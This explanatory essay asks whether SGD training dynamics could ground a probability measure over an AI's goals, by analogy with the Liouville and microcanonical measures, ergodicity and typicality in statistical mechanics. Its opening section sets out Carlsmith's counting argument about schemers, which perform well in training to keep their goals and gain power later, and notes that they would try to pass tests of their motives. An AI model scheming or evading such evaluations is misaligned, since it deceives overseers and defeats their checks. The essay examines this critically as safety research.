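# Can training dynamics justify a probability measure over an AI's goals, as physics justifies the Liouville measure?

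## Why counting possible goals needs a measure

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a counting argument is an inference from "more of the possible outcomes of training have property X" to "training will probably produce X". The best-known example concerns scheming. A schemer is an AI system that performs well in training to advance its own goals, which extend beyond training. The argument is that many more goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would make it perform well without scheming, so a capable system that performs well is probably a schemer.

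Physicists reason in a similar way in statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of gases and other bulk matter from the motion of their particles. They expect the gas in a box to be spread evenly because nearly all arrangements of its molecules are evenly spread. Both inferences rely on a measure, a rule that assigns a size to every region of a space of possibilities. Physicists can defend theirs, at least in part, by pointing to how molecules move. It is much less clear whether the way training changes the numbers inside an AI system could support a measure over its goals.

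### What training does

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on its input (a text, say) and on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers start with random weights and run a program that adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of the desired ones on the training data. With the data fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so we can picture it as the height of a landscape over parameter space, where each point is one setting of all the weights.

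Gradient descent is a way of walking downhill in that landscape. At each step the program computes the slope of the loss in every direction (the gradient, $\nabla L$) and moves the weights a little way against it:

$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \nabla L(w)$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Take a network with one weight and the loss $(w-3)^2$. Its slope at $w$ is $2(w-3)$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ a run that starts at 0 goes to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on towards 3. Real training sets are too large to use in full at every step, so developers estimate the slope from a small random batch of data each time. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In reinforcement learning the program pushes a reward up rather than a loss down, but the picture is much the same.

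If the network has two weights and the loss is $(w_1+w_2-3)^2$, every point on the line $w_1+w_2=3$ has a loss of zero, so the data don't favour any of them. The point that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes. A run from (0, 0) therefore ends at (1.5, 1.5), and a run from (2, 0) ends at (2.5, 0.5). Inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learning process favour one solution over another. The dispute about counting goals is over what to assume when the data leave many solutions open and the inductive bias is poorly understood.

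### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out the case for expecting schemers in detail. It defines a schemer as a model that understands that it is in training and what the training rewards, and that aims at that reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer must therefore care about what happens after the "episode", the period over which training pressures the model to optimise. The usual argument for why scoring well would bring power later is that training alters the goals of a model that scores badly, while a model that scores well keeps its goals until it can act on them. Carlsmith is not sure this would work, since training might go on altering a high scorer's goals too. His gut estimate was a chance of about 25 percent that a goal-directed system somewhat above human level would be a schemer if trained by the ordinary methods of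 the time on long real-world tasks.

His counting argument runs as follows.

1. Several classes of model would get high reward in training. Besides schemers there are "training saints", which pursue the very goal that training rewards; models that pursue something else which happens to go along with it; and models that want reward on the episode for its own sake.
2. Every class except the schemers needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards a model for getting gold coins during the episode, a training saint has to value exactly that, and a model with a neighbouring goal has to value something that tracks gold coins very closely.
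3. Schemers can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time has a reason to scheme, and so has one that wants staples, or happiness.
4. In this sense there are "more" schemers that perform well in training than non-schemers that do so.
5. Other things equal, then, SGD should be expected to produce a schemer.

The third premise holds only if scheming is a good way to serve such goals. If it is, the premise has wide appeal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally, for example, calls scheming "convergent" on the grounds that avoiding detection is useful for many different misaligned goals.

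Carlsmith himself doubts the last step, the direct move from relative numbers to a prediction about SGD. He calls this the "strict" counting argument and does not see how to make good sense of it. On its most natural reading, the argument assumes that SGD works like a uniform random draw from all the individual models that get high reward. On this reading, schemers get most of the probability because they make up most of those models. On a more modest reading, SGD favours some of these models over others, but we don't know which, so we treat them all as equally likely to be favoured.

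But whole classes of model might differ in ways that matter to training. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner without knowing which cuisine he likes. Suppose his town has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican. The Mexican restaurant has a 1 in 11 chance if we spread probability evenly over restaurants, but a 1 in 2 chance if we spread it evenly over cuisines. If Bob prefers Mexican food, neither figure is a good guide to where he went.

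A count can also leave out how strongly training selects among goals. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories build cars. Carlsmith supposes, with numbers he made up, that there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent cuts the remaining goals by at least half. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the odds, and he reports an informal estimate that training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But this toy calculation implicitly uses a measure over goals both to set the $2^{100}$ ratio and to define what counts as half of the remaining goals.

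The version that influences Carlsmith's own view is one he calls "hazy". He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong account of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals matters here. Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the idea that a model games its training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, although nothing rules that out either. He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled, and critics have since attacked counting arguments in general. It depends less on a measure than the strict version does, but it still needs one. If schemer-like goals, however varied, make up only a tiny part of the space that training is likely to reach, their variety is no reason to worry.

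### "More" in a continuous space

Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and that, because it is apparently infinite, it needs a measure rather than a count. The distinction matters because an infinite set can have as many members as one of its parts. For example, halving pairs each number between 0 and 1 with exactly one number between 0 and 1/2, so the two intervals have equally many points. Calling the whole interval larger requires length, which is only one of very many possible measures.

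The choice of measure changes the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot. Suppose the side length $X$ is uniform on [0, 1], so that equal intervals of length are equally probable. The chance that a cube has a side of at most 1/2 is then 1/2. Each face has area $Y = X^2$, which is at most 1/4 exactly when the side is at most 1/2. So the chance that $Y$ is at most 1/4 is also 1/2, although [0, 1/4] is only a quarter of the range of areas. The area is therefore not uniform, and its density, $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, is highest near zero. If we assume instead that area is uniform, the chance that a cube has a side of at most 1/2 is 1/4, and if we assume that volume is uniform, it is 1/8. The claim that most cubes have sides longer than six inches is therefore true if area or volume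 is uniform, but false if length is.

We have the same freedom to choose a measure over a network's weights. A programmer can store a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 as the square of another number $u$. The network can still compute exactly the same functions, but a uniform distribution over $u$ is not uniform over $w$. Carlsmith points out that a real computer allows only finitely many settings of the weights, so we could literally count them. But counting them also imposes a measure, which depends on the number format. The usual binary format for fractions has as many representable numbers between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1/2 and 1, so counting settings gives small weights a far larger share than measuring by length does. It would be odd if the probability that a system schemes depended on how its hardware rounds numbers.

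### Ignorance or motion

The usual justification for spreading probability evenly is the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. Laplace based his account of probability on this principle, and Keynes, who distrusted it, named it in 1921. It works well enough for a prize behind one of three doors. In the cube factory, a simple form of a paradox that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889, it gives one event several probabilities, because we are equally ignorant about lengths, areas and volumes. The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by asking which redescriptions leave a problem essentially the same and requiring probabilities to stay the same under all of them. This sometimes helps. If it should make no difference whether we measure the cubes in feet or metres, the probability of the interval from $a$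 to $b$ must be proportional to $\log b - \log a$, and then lengths and areas agree. For cubes with sides between 1 and 3 feet, the chance of a side below 2 feet is about 0.63 using either. But someone has to decide which redescriptions count, and whether a given factory makes cubes in these proportions is still an empirical question. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, concludes that Jaynes's solution fails and that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form.

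In physics, the right way to count possibilities depends on empirical facts. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. Counting particle by particle gives four arrangements, and if these are equally probable, the chance that both particles are in the first state is 1 in 4. For photons, there are only three equally probable arrangements, so the chance is 1 in 3. For electrons, which cannot share a state, it is zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody could have worked out a priori which count applies to which particle. North's *An Empirical Approach to Symmetry and Probability* (2010) argues more broadly that probabilities based on symmetry succeed for empirical reasons, not because of an a priori principle of indifference. Norton's *Problems for Probability* observes that even the equal odds of dice come from making them perfect cubes and rolling them vigorously.

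A justification by dynamics starts from the law by which the system moves. The main requirement is invariance, which means that the measure of a set of states should not change merely because time passes. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, illustrates this with two maps, each of which repeatedly sends numbers between 0 and 1 to numbers in the same range. The tent map doubles a number below 1/2 and sends any other $y$ to $2(1-y)$. The numbers that land in [0, a] are those in [0, a/2] and [1 − a/2, 1], which have a total length of $a$, so the tent map preserves ordinary length. The logistic map sends $x$ to $4x(1-x)$. The numbers that land in the top quarter of the interval are those in the middle half, from 1/4 to 3/4, so this map does not preserve length. It preserves a measure with density $1/(\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)})$,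 which gives extra weight to both ends. Both maps act on the same interval, so the difference between these measures comes from the laws of motion.

Another advantage of using dynamics is that changing the variable does no harm, although it undermined the principle of indifference in the cube factory. The tent map and the logistic map describe the same motion in different variables. Setting $x = \sin^2(\pi y/2)$ turns the tent map for $y$ into the logistic map for $x$, and it turns ordinary length on $y$ into the lopsided measure on $x$. For example, the stretch of $x$ from 0 to 1/4 matches the stretch of $y$ from 0 to 1/3, and both get probability 1/3. The probabilities agree because anyone who changes the variable must also rewrite the law of motion, which changes the preserved measure to match.

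Physicists and philosophers of physics disagree about this. Jaynes held that the probabilities in statistical mechanics express what we know about a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) reports two objections. The obvious one is that kettles boil because of what their molecules do, not because of what anyone knows. The more specific one is that if the motion conserves some quantity, the system can never enter some parts of the space, yet a distribution based on ignorance may give those parts a positive probability. The second objection applies to the network with two weights, because an even distribution over a stretch of its zero-loss line would include many points that a run from (0, 0) cannot reach.

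### Five questions for any measure

Justifying a measure by a system's dynamics requires answering five questions, whether the system is a gas, a roulette wheel or a network in training.

1. Do the dynamics preserve the measure? For a gas, ordinary volume in the space of positions and momenta passes this test, by a theorem of Liouville. For a training process one has to look at the update rule.

2. Is it the only measure they preserve? Invariance alone rarely suffices. The tent map leaves the number 2/3 where it is, so a measure that puts all its weight on 2/3 is invariant as well. Werndl excludes such cases by also tying the measure to the distribution of starting states, and she proves uniqueness results for ergodic systems, those that from almost every start spend in each region a share of time equal to its share of the measure.

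3. Does the system reach it in the time available? The definition of ergodicity concerns infinite time, and averages over a long but finite time can differ greatly from averages over an infinite one. Training runs stop.

4. Does it fix the odds of the property we care about? Weights are not goals. All the points on the line $w_1+w_2=3$ might compute the same function, in which case it would not matter how a measure spreads its weight among them. The opposite can happen too: someone might have an excellent measure over weights and no idea which weights amount to which goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves the matter about there. Its verdict on deceptive alignment, a near relative of scheming, ranges from "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's inductive biases and on how people deploy it.

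5. Do observed frequencies agree? The bare principle of indifference makes no contact with frequencies: a coin that lands heads six times in ten still has two sides. A measure with a basis in dynamics ought to do better, because people can run the system many times and compare. With goals there is an obstacle that gases do not present. A schemer would try to pass the tests meant to reveal its motives, so a tally of trained models by their behaviour could put schemers and training saints in the same column.

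## A gas in a box: Liouville's theorem and ergodicity

Physicists measure sets of states of a gas by volume, in a space whose coordinates are the positions and momenta of all its molecules. The motion of the molecules preserves this volume, which can be proved in a few lines. It is much harder to show that this makes volume the right guide to what a gas will do, and philosophers of physics still disagree about whether anyone has.

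### The state of a gas as a point

Suppose a gas consists of $n$ molecules, each small enough to treat as a point. Three numbers give a molecule's position, and three more give its momentum, which is its mass times its velocity in each direction. The complete state of the gas is therefore a list of $6n$ numbers, or a single point in a $6n$-dimensional space called phase space. A cubic centimetre of air contains about $2.7\times10^{19}$ molecules, so its phase space has about $1.6\times10^{20}$ dimensions.

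As the molecules move, this point traces out a curve, the trajectory of the gas. Write $q_i$ for the position coordinates and $p_i$ for the momenta, with $i$ running from 1 to $3n$, and let $H(q,p)$ be the total energy, which physicists call the Hamiltonian. Hamilton's equations give the rate at which each coordinate changes:

$\dot q_i = \dfrac{\partial H}{\partial p_i}, \qquad \dot p_i = -\dfrac{\partial H}{\partial q_i}$

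A ball of mass $m$ at height $q$, for example, has energy $H = p^2/2m + mgq$. The first equation gives the rate of change of its height as $p/m$, its velocity. The second gives the rate of change of its momentum as $-mg$, the pull of gravity. Each state has exactly one future and one past, so two trajectories cannot cross.

### Why the volume stays the same

We now follow a whole region of phase space instead of a single point. For a system with one position and one momentum, we start with a tiny rectangle of states with sides $\Delta q$ and $\Delta p$. If the right-hand edge moves faster than the left-hand edge, the rectangle gets wider. The difference in speed is $(\partial\dot q/\partial q)\,\Delta q$, so the width grows at a rate of $\partial\dot q/\partial q$ per unit of width. Likewise, the height grows at a rate of $\partial\dot p/\partial p$ per unit of height. The rectangle may also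 lean over, but that doesn't change its area. The growth rate per unit of area is therefore the sum of these two rates, which is the divergence of the flow.

With $3n$ pairs of coordinates there are $3n$ such sums to add up. Hamilton's equations turn the total into

$\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{3n}\left(\frac{\partial \dot q_i}{\partial q_i}+\frac{\partial \dot p_i}{\partial p_i}\right)=\sum_{i=1}^{3n}\left(\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial q_i\,\partial p_i}-\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial p_i\,\partial q_i}\right)=0$

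because the order in which we take two derivatives makes no difference. The divergence is zero everywhere, so every small region keeps its volume, and so does any large region, since we can cut it into small ones. This is Liouville's theorem.

The shape of a region can change greatly. For example, suppose particles of mass 1 move freely along a line, starting with positions between 0 and 1 and momenta between 1 and 2. After ten seconds the slowest have moved 10 units and the fastest 20. The square of states has become a long, slanting parallelogram, but its base and height are still 1, so its area is too.

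The proof works for any number of molecules and any forces between them that come from an energy function. Other forces, such as friction, can make regions shrink under Newton's equations, as Frigg and Werndl (2023) point out in *Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*. The result also depends on the choice of variables. If we describe the falling ball by its height and the cube of its momentum, areas in those variables grow and shrink. The motion still preserves the original measure, but that measure has an uneven density in the new variables, just as the tent map's even measure became uneven in the variables of the logistic map.

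### The microcanonical measure

An isolated gas conserves its total energy, so its trajectory stays on the surface where $H$ equals some fixed value $E$. This surface has one dimension fewer than the phase space. Every part of it therefore has volume zero, and we can't use ordinary volume to compare them.

To get round this, physicists start with a thin shell of states whose energies lie between $E$ and $E+\delta E$. No trajectory enters or leaves the shell, and by Liouville's theorem regions inside it keep their volume. The shell is thin where energy changes steeply from point to point and thick where it changes slowly: its thickness is $\delta E/\lVert\nabla H\rVert$, where $\nabla H$ is the gradient of the energy. Dividing by $\delta E$ and letting the shell shrink leaves a measure on the surface itself. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*,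 gives it as

$\mu_E(R)=\displaystyle\int_R \frac{d\sigma}{\lVert\nabla H\rVert}$

where $d\sigma$ is a small piece of ordinary surface area. Divided by the size of the whole accessible surface, this is the microcanonical measure. Textbooks often describe it as uniform on the energy surface, which is a little misleading, since equal patches of surface area usually get unequal weights.

We can check the result by hand for a ball that bounces forever on a hard floor. With $m=g=1$, the energy surface is the curve $p^2/2+q=E$, and the formula gives a measure that is uniform in momentum. The ball is in the top quarter of its range of heights exactly when the size of its momentum is less than half the maximum, so that quarter has probability 1/2. The ball does spend half its time there. Dropped from one metre, it takes 0.45 seconds to reach the floor and 0.23 seconds to fall the first 25 centimetres.

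The agreement holds because, with only one position and one momentum, a state moves along its curve at speed exactly $\lVert\nabla H\rVert$, so dividing length by that speed gives time. The microcanonical measure of a stretch of the curve is therefore the time the ball spends on it. We would like a similar result for a gas, but its energy surface has an enormous number of dimensions, and its trajectory is still only a curve.

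### Many measures are invariant

Liouville's theorem implies that the microcanonical measure is invariant, but this alone doesn't justify using it, because there are always other invariant measures. For example, a ball in a rectangular box that hits two opposite walls at right angles goes back and forth along one line forever. A measure that puts all its weight on this motion, in proportion to the time the ball spends on each part of the line, is also invariant.

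If some quantity besides energy is conserved, it divides the energy surface into regions that no trajectory can leave. We can then double the weight of one region and reduce the others to compensate, which gives another invariant measure. In the full phase space, as Gibbs noted, every density that depends only on the energy stays constant in time. So something besides Liouville's theorem has to single out one measure.

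### What ergodicity adds

The usual candidate is ergodicity. Let $\phi_t(x)$ be the state that $x$ turns into after time $t$, and let $f$ be any quantity that depends on the state, such as the pressure on one wall. Its time average from the start $x$ is

$f^*(x)=\displaystyle\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\int_0^T f(\phi_t(x))\,dt$

The phase average of $f$, written $\bar f$, is its average over the energy surface, weighted by the microcanonical measure. Birkhoff's theorem shows that the time average $f^*$ exists for almost all starting states, meaning all except a set of measure zero. The time average is the same from every point on a trajectory, and the average of $f^*$ over the surface equals $\bar f$. None of this requires ergodicity, and time averages may still differ from one trajectory to another.

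A system is ergodic if the time average of $f$ equals its average over the energy surface, so that $f^*(x)=\bar f$ for almost every $x$ and every $f$ with a finite average. If we let $f$ be 1 inside some region and 0 outside it, this becomes the earlier definition in terms of shares of time. Equivalently, we cannot split the energy surface into two regions of positive size that trajectories never leave.

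An older, stronger version of the idea supposed that an isolated gas would eventually pass through every state with its energy. Van Lith (2001), in *Ergodic Theory, Interpretations of Probability and the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, explains that this is impossible except in trivial cases like the bouncing ball, because a one-dimensional curve of this kind cannot fill a surface of higher dimension. The modern definition requires only that the gas spend the right share of its time in each region of that surface.

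If a system is ergodic with respect to $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ is also the only invariant probability measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to $\lambda$. A measure is absolutely continuous with respect to $\lambda$ if it gives size zero to every set to which $\lambda$ gives size zero.

To see why, suppose $\lambda'$ also meets these conditions, and take any region $A$. The system spends a share $\lambda(A)$ of its time in $A$ from every start outside a set of size zero by $\lambda$. By absolute continuity, that set also has size zero by $\lambda'$, so the average share of time in $A$, weighting starts by $\lambda'$, is $\lambda(A)$. But $\lambda'$ is invariant, so under the same weighting the probability of finding the system in $A$ is $\lambda'(A)$ at every moment, and the average share of time must also be $\lambda'(A)$. The two measures therefore agree on every region.

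The ball that hits two walls at right angles moves along a line of microcanonical measure zero. A measure that puts all its weight on that line isn't absolutely continuous, so it isn't a counterexample. Critics of ergodic theory repeatedly ask whether it is fair to exclude such measures.

### Which systems are ergodic?

Ergodicity has been proved for few systems. In 1970 Yakov Sinai proved it for a point that moves at constant speed on a table with a round post in the middle, where a point that leaves at one edge comes back at the opposite edge. This system is mathematically equivalent to two colliding discs. The proof depends on the post's curve, which makes two nearly parallel paths bounce off in different directions, so small differences grow quickly. In 2013 Nándor Simányi published a proof for any number of hard balls in a box whose opposite sides are joined in the same way. His proof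 holds the total momentum fixed, since such a box conserves it. For balls in a cubic box with reflecting walls, Frigg reported in 2008 that there were proofs for at most four balls. He also notes that molecules aren't hard balls, and that it was an open question whether systems with more realistic forces are ergodic.

Some familiar systems are certainly not ergodic. In an ideal gas, the textbook example of statistical mechanics, the molecules never interact, so each keeps its own energy forever. If one molecule starts with one unit of energy and another with nine, they will never have five each, even though the total would be the same. In a solid, molecules vibrate about fixed positions in a lattice, so the trajectory reaches only a small part of the energy surface.

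The Kac ring is a toy model in which we can follow the failure exactly. It has 1,000 balls, each black or white, at equally spaced places on a circle, and 100 of the gaps between neighbouring places are marked at random. At each tick, every ball moves one place clockwise and changes colour if it crosses a marked gap. If all the balls start white, about 55 percent are white after ten ticks, and the colours then stay close to even for a long while, which resembles a gas spreading out. After 2,000 ticks, however, every ball has crossed every mark twice, so all are white again. The ring has passed through at most 2,000 of the $2^{1000}$ possible colourings. Frigg cites the ring and a system of uncoupled oscillators as examples of thermodynamic behaviour without ergodicity.

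The Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser (KAM) theorem shows that ergodicity can fail even when a system's parts interact. In a set of oscillators that do not interact, each keeps its own energy, and the trajectory of the whole system winds around a doughnut-shaped surface, a torus, which it never leaves. If the oscillators are weakly coupled, then under fairly general conditions most of the tori survive in a slightly bent form and still confine the trajectories that start on them. Together these tori take up a positive share of the energy surface, so the system is not ergodic. However, the theorem covers only weak coupling, and the maximum strength it covers falls steeply as the number of parts rises. It therefore leaves open how much of a real gas's energy surface such tori occupy.

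When a system isn't ergodic, its dynamics still determine part of the measure. By the ergodic decomposition theorem, which Frigg and Werndl call intuitively surprising, the states of any system that preserves a probability measure divide uniquely into parts such that no trajectory leaves its part and the motion within each part is ergodic. The dynamics determine how to weight the states within a part, but not how much weight each part should get as a whole, because no trajectory goes from one part to another. In an ideal gas, the weights of the parts depend on how the molecules originally got their energies.

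### Short measurements and infinite averages

Suppose a gas is ergodic after all. The traditional argument is that a pressure gauge takes far longer to respond than molecules take to collide, so it registers an average over time. This average is supposed to be close to the infinite-time average, which equals the microcanonical average because the gas is ergodic. That would explain why physicists get the right answer by averaging over the energy surface.

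Van Lith raises objections to this. If every measurement gave an infinite-time average, repeated measurements on a gas would always agree, and nobody could watch it spread through a room. It also isn't obvious why a slow measurement must produce an average at all. And ergodicity alone doesn't determine how fast finite-time averages converge to the infinite-time average.

A gas would take an extremely long time to explore its whole energy surface. If we record only which half of the box each of 100 molecules is in, there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, possible records. A gas that produced a billion new records every second would need nearly three thousand times the present age of the universe to produce them all. Boltzmann estimated that a cubic centimetre of air would take about $10^{10^{19}}$ seconds to return close to its starting state. A gauge settles within a second, and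 in that time the gas visits a vanishingly small part of the energy surface, so the microcanonical average must work for some reason other than the gas having visited all of it.

Part of the explanation must lie in the quantities that physicists measure. Aleksandr Khinchin studied quantities that are sums of one term for each of a gas's $n$ molecules. He proved that their time averages differ from their phase averages by more than a fraction of order $n^{-1/4}$ only in a region whose microcanonical measure is also at most of order $n^{-1/4}$. For $10^{24}$ molecules, $n^{-1/4}$ is one in a million. The proof does not assume ergodicity, but it does assume that the total energy is the sum of the molecules' separate energies. Strictly, that excludes the collisions by which a gas reaches equilibrium, a difficulty that Khinchin called a methodological paradox. He replied that short-range forces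 act in only a tiny part of phase space, and later mathematicians proved similar results for very large systems with interactions.

### Can we ignore sets of measure zero?

Results in ergodic theory hold for "almost all" starting states, meaning all except a set of measure zero. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar has stressed that assuming these exceptions never occur requires an argument.

Sets of measure zero can be large in other ways. Every stretch of the number line, however short, contains infinitely many fractions. But we can list the fractions between 0 and 1 and cover the first with an interval of length 1/2,000, the second with one of length 1/4,000, and so on, so that the intervals cover a total length of at most 1/1,000. We could start with as short an interval as we like, so the fractions have total length zero. Topology has another way to compare sizes, called Baire category, which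 classes some sets of length zero as large and the rest of the line as small.

A state in a set of measure zero can still occur. For example, mechanics allows a ball to hit two opposite walls at right angles. Frigg responds that whether a particular gas started in one of the exceptional states is a matter of fact. The success of statistical mechanics suggests that such starts are rare in nature, but measure theory can't establish that they are.

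The reasoning is also circular. As van Lith observes, ergodic theory was supposed to show that the microcanonical measure gives the right probabilities. If we dismiss the exceptional states because their microcanonical measure is zero, we are already treating that measure as a guide to probability. A measure concentrated on the exceptional states would give them probability one.

### Malament and Zabell's defence

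In 1980 David Malament and Sandy Zabell offered an explanation that relies on two claims instead of time averages. The first, a result like Khinchin's, is that in a large system the quantities physicists measure have nearly the same value over nearly all of the energy surface. For example, the share of an ideal gas's molecules in the left half of a box typically departs from one half by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or $5\times10^{-11}$ for $10^{20}$ molecules. The second claim is that the microcanonical measure gives the actual probability of finding the gas in each region of that surface. If both are true, even a single brief measurement will almost certainly give a value close to the phase average.

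They base the claim about probability on uniqueness. They argue that the actual probabilities for a gas in equilibrium should not change with time and should be absolutely continuous with respect to the microcanonical measure. If the gas is ergodic, only the microcanonical measure meets both conditions.

Malament and Zabell also try to make absolute continuity plausible, which would deal with the problem of measure zero. Their principle is that displacing a set of states very slightly should only slightly change the probability of finding the system in it. A measure with all its weight on a single state fails this test, because even a tiny shift can change the probability of a set containing that state from one to zero. They prove that the principle is equivalent to absolute continuity. This helps because there are physical reasons to expect small displacements to make little difference.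 Outside disturbances constantly shift the state of a gas, and no instrument can fix that state exactly.

The other premise, that equilibrium probabilities never change, is hard to reconcile with how gases reach equilibrium. Leeds (1989), in *Malament and Zabell on Gibbs Phase Averaging*, objects that their explanation begs questions about how equilibrium in thermodynamics relates to equilibrium of a probability distribution. If the microcanonical distribution is correct for a gas today, running Hamilton's equations backwards shows that it was also correct yesterday, when all the gas may have been behind a partition in the left half of the box. The states in which all $n$ molecules of an ideal gas are on the left take up only $2^{-n}$ of the energy surface. By Liouville's theorem, the region that evolves out of them after we remove the partition keeps that size, so a distribution that starts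 out uniform over it can never become uniform over the whole surface.

The region can instead stretch into threads so fine that they run through every part of the surface in the right proportion. Mathematicians call a system mixing if this happens to every region of positive size. In a mixing system, the average of any bounded quantity approaches its microcanonical value over time from any absolutely continuous starting distribution. Mixing is strictly stronger than ergodicity, and it belongs to the large part of the subject that Lebowitz and Penrose (1973), in *Modern ergodic theory*, describe as going beyond the equality of time averages and ensemble averages. But mixing, like ergodicity, concerns the limit of infinite time, and it does not tell us how soon a system gets close to that limit. Van Lith proposes a weaker definition of equilibrium, which lets the averages of the relevant quantities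 vary within small fixed bounds. A gas can then reach equilibrium, but many distributions qualify as equilibrium instead of exactly one.

### Earman and Rédei, and systems that are nearly ergodic

John Earman and Miklós Rédei reject this approach. Statistical mechanics works for systems that aren't ergodic, so something other than ergodicity must explain its success there. That explanation would presumably also work for ergodic systems, so ergodicity would have no role. Van Lith finds their argument convincing. It assumes that gases and solids behave as they do for the same reason. That assumption has some support, because the same averaging procedure succeeds for molecules of very different kinds, as Batterman emphasises in *Why Equilibrium Statistical Mechanics Works* (1998).

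They also challenge the claim that the microcanonical measure is the unique invariant measure. If a system is even slightly non-ergodic, we can divide its energy surface into separate regions and weight them differently to get infinitely many invariant measures. These measures can give very different averages. We expect their predictions to be false, but the dynamics give us no reason to prefer the microcanonical weights.

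Peter Vranas replied in 1998 that being slightly short of ergodic is good enough. A system is epsilon-ergodic if its motion is ergodic on a part of the energy surface that has measure $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ very small. This allows for a few surviving tori. Suppose that the system is epsilon-ergodic and that the actual probabilities are invariant. Suppose too that every set whose microcanonical measure is at most $\varepsilon$ has an actual probability of at most $\varepsilon_2$. Vranas proves that the actual probability of any set then differs from its microcanonical measure by at most

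$2\varepsilon_2+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$

If both small numbers are 0.001, the difference is at most about 0.003, which is negligible for most purposes. According to van Lith, Vranas's approach can also be adapted to probabilities that are only approximately constant, so it helps somewhat with Leeds's objection too.

The evidence that real systems are epsilon-ergodic comes mainly from computer simulations. Frigg lists the cases that Vranas reviews. A long chain of particles joined by slightly irregular springs appears to be epsilon-ergodic, as does a gas with a fairly realistic force between its molecules (the Lennard-Jones force) at energies high enough for quantum effects not to matter. Vranas drew only a tentative conclusion from these results. Frigg and Werndl go further in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity* (2013), arguing that gases behave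 thermodynamically if they are epsilon-ergodic and that there is evidence that the relevant ones are. This seems reasonable for gases, but it doesn't cover solids, whose molecules stay near their places in the lattice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the approach leaves out large classes of systems to which statistical mechanics applies.

Even for gases, much depends on the premise that sets of very small volume have very small probability. Without it, all the probability could be on the leftover tori, and Earman and Rédei's objection would stand. Absolute continuity does not guarantee the premise, since an absolutely continuous distribution can put nearly all its probability on a set of small but positive volume. Vranas argues for the premise from the limited precision of measurement, but he admits that he cannot justify all his assumptions.

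Malament and Zabell instead appeal briefly to how someone prepares a system or brings it to equilibrium. Frigg objects that the success of statistical mechanics shouldn't depend on how people prepare gases, since this would bring a human element into physics. But gases can also be produced without people, as when a volcano releases gas, and neither a volcano nor a laboratory pump controls the positions and momenta of molecules anywhere near precisely enough to put them all on a set of tiny volume. So the premise is plausible, but it is a claim about the processes that produce gases and does not follow from Hamilton's equations for the gas in the box.

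## A gas in a box: typicality

Several physicists, including Sheldon Goldstein and Joel Lebowitz, follow Boltzmann in explaining that a gas spreads through its box because nearly every state it could have started in leads it to spread. This explanation doesn't rely on ergodic theory's averages over infinite time. It still needs a measure to define "nearly every", but perhaps a much less exact one.

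### Macrostates and Boltzmann's entropy

Nobody can observe the exact positions and momenta of all the molecules in a gas. Instruments register large-scale properties, such as the pressure and density in each part of the box. A macrostate is a set of detailed states that are alike in these properties. Macrostates don't overlap, and together they cover the energy surface. If $\Gamma_M$ is the region of the surface that belongs to macrostate $M$, and $\mu_E$ is the microcanonical measure, Boltzmann's entropy is

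$S_B(M)=k_B\log\mu_E(\Gamma_M)$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. A gas has the entropy of whichever macrostate its detailed state currently lies in. Its entropy therefore rises when it moves into a larger region.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. In an ideal gas of $n = 10^{20}$ molecules, the states with every molecule in the left half of the box occupy a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the energy surface. The whole surface is larger than this region by a factor of about $10^{3\times10^{19}}$, but the difference in entropy is only $k_B\,n\log 2$, or about a thousandth of a joule per kelvin.

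### How large is the evenly spread macrostate?

We call a gas evenly spread if between 49 and 51 percent of its molecules are in the left half of the box. Under the microcanonical measure, the positions of the $n$ molecules in an ideal gas are independent, and each molecule is equally likely to be in either half. The states with exactly $k$ molecules on the left therefore have measure $\binom{n}{k}/2^n$, which is also the probability of $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a fair coin. The standard deviation of $k$ is $\sqrt n/2$.

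With 1,000 molecules the standard deviation is about 16, while the evenly spread macrostate allows a departure of only 10 from the average of 500. That macrostate covers about 49 percent of the energy surface, so it doesn't dominate. If we relax the definition to allow between 45 and 55 percent of the molecules in each half of the box, it covers 99.86 percent.

With $10^{20}$ molecules the standard deviation is five billion, but the original definition now allows a departure of $10^{18}$, which is 200 million standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent quantities, gives a bound on everything outside the macrostate:

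$\mu_E(\text{uneven})\le 2e^{-2n(0.01)^2}<10^{-8\times10^{15}}$

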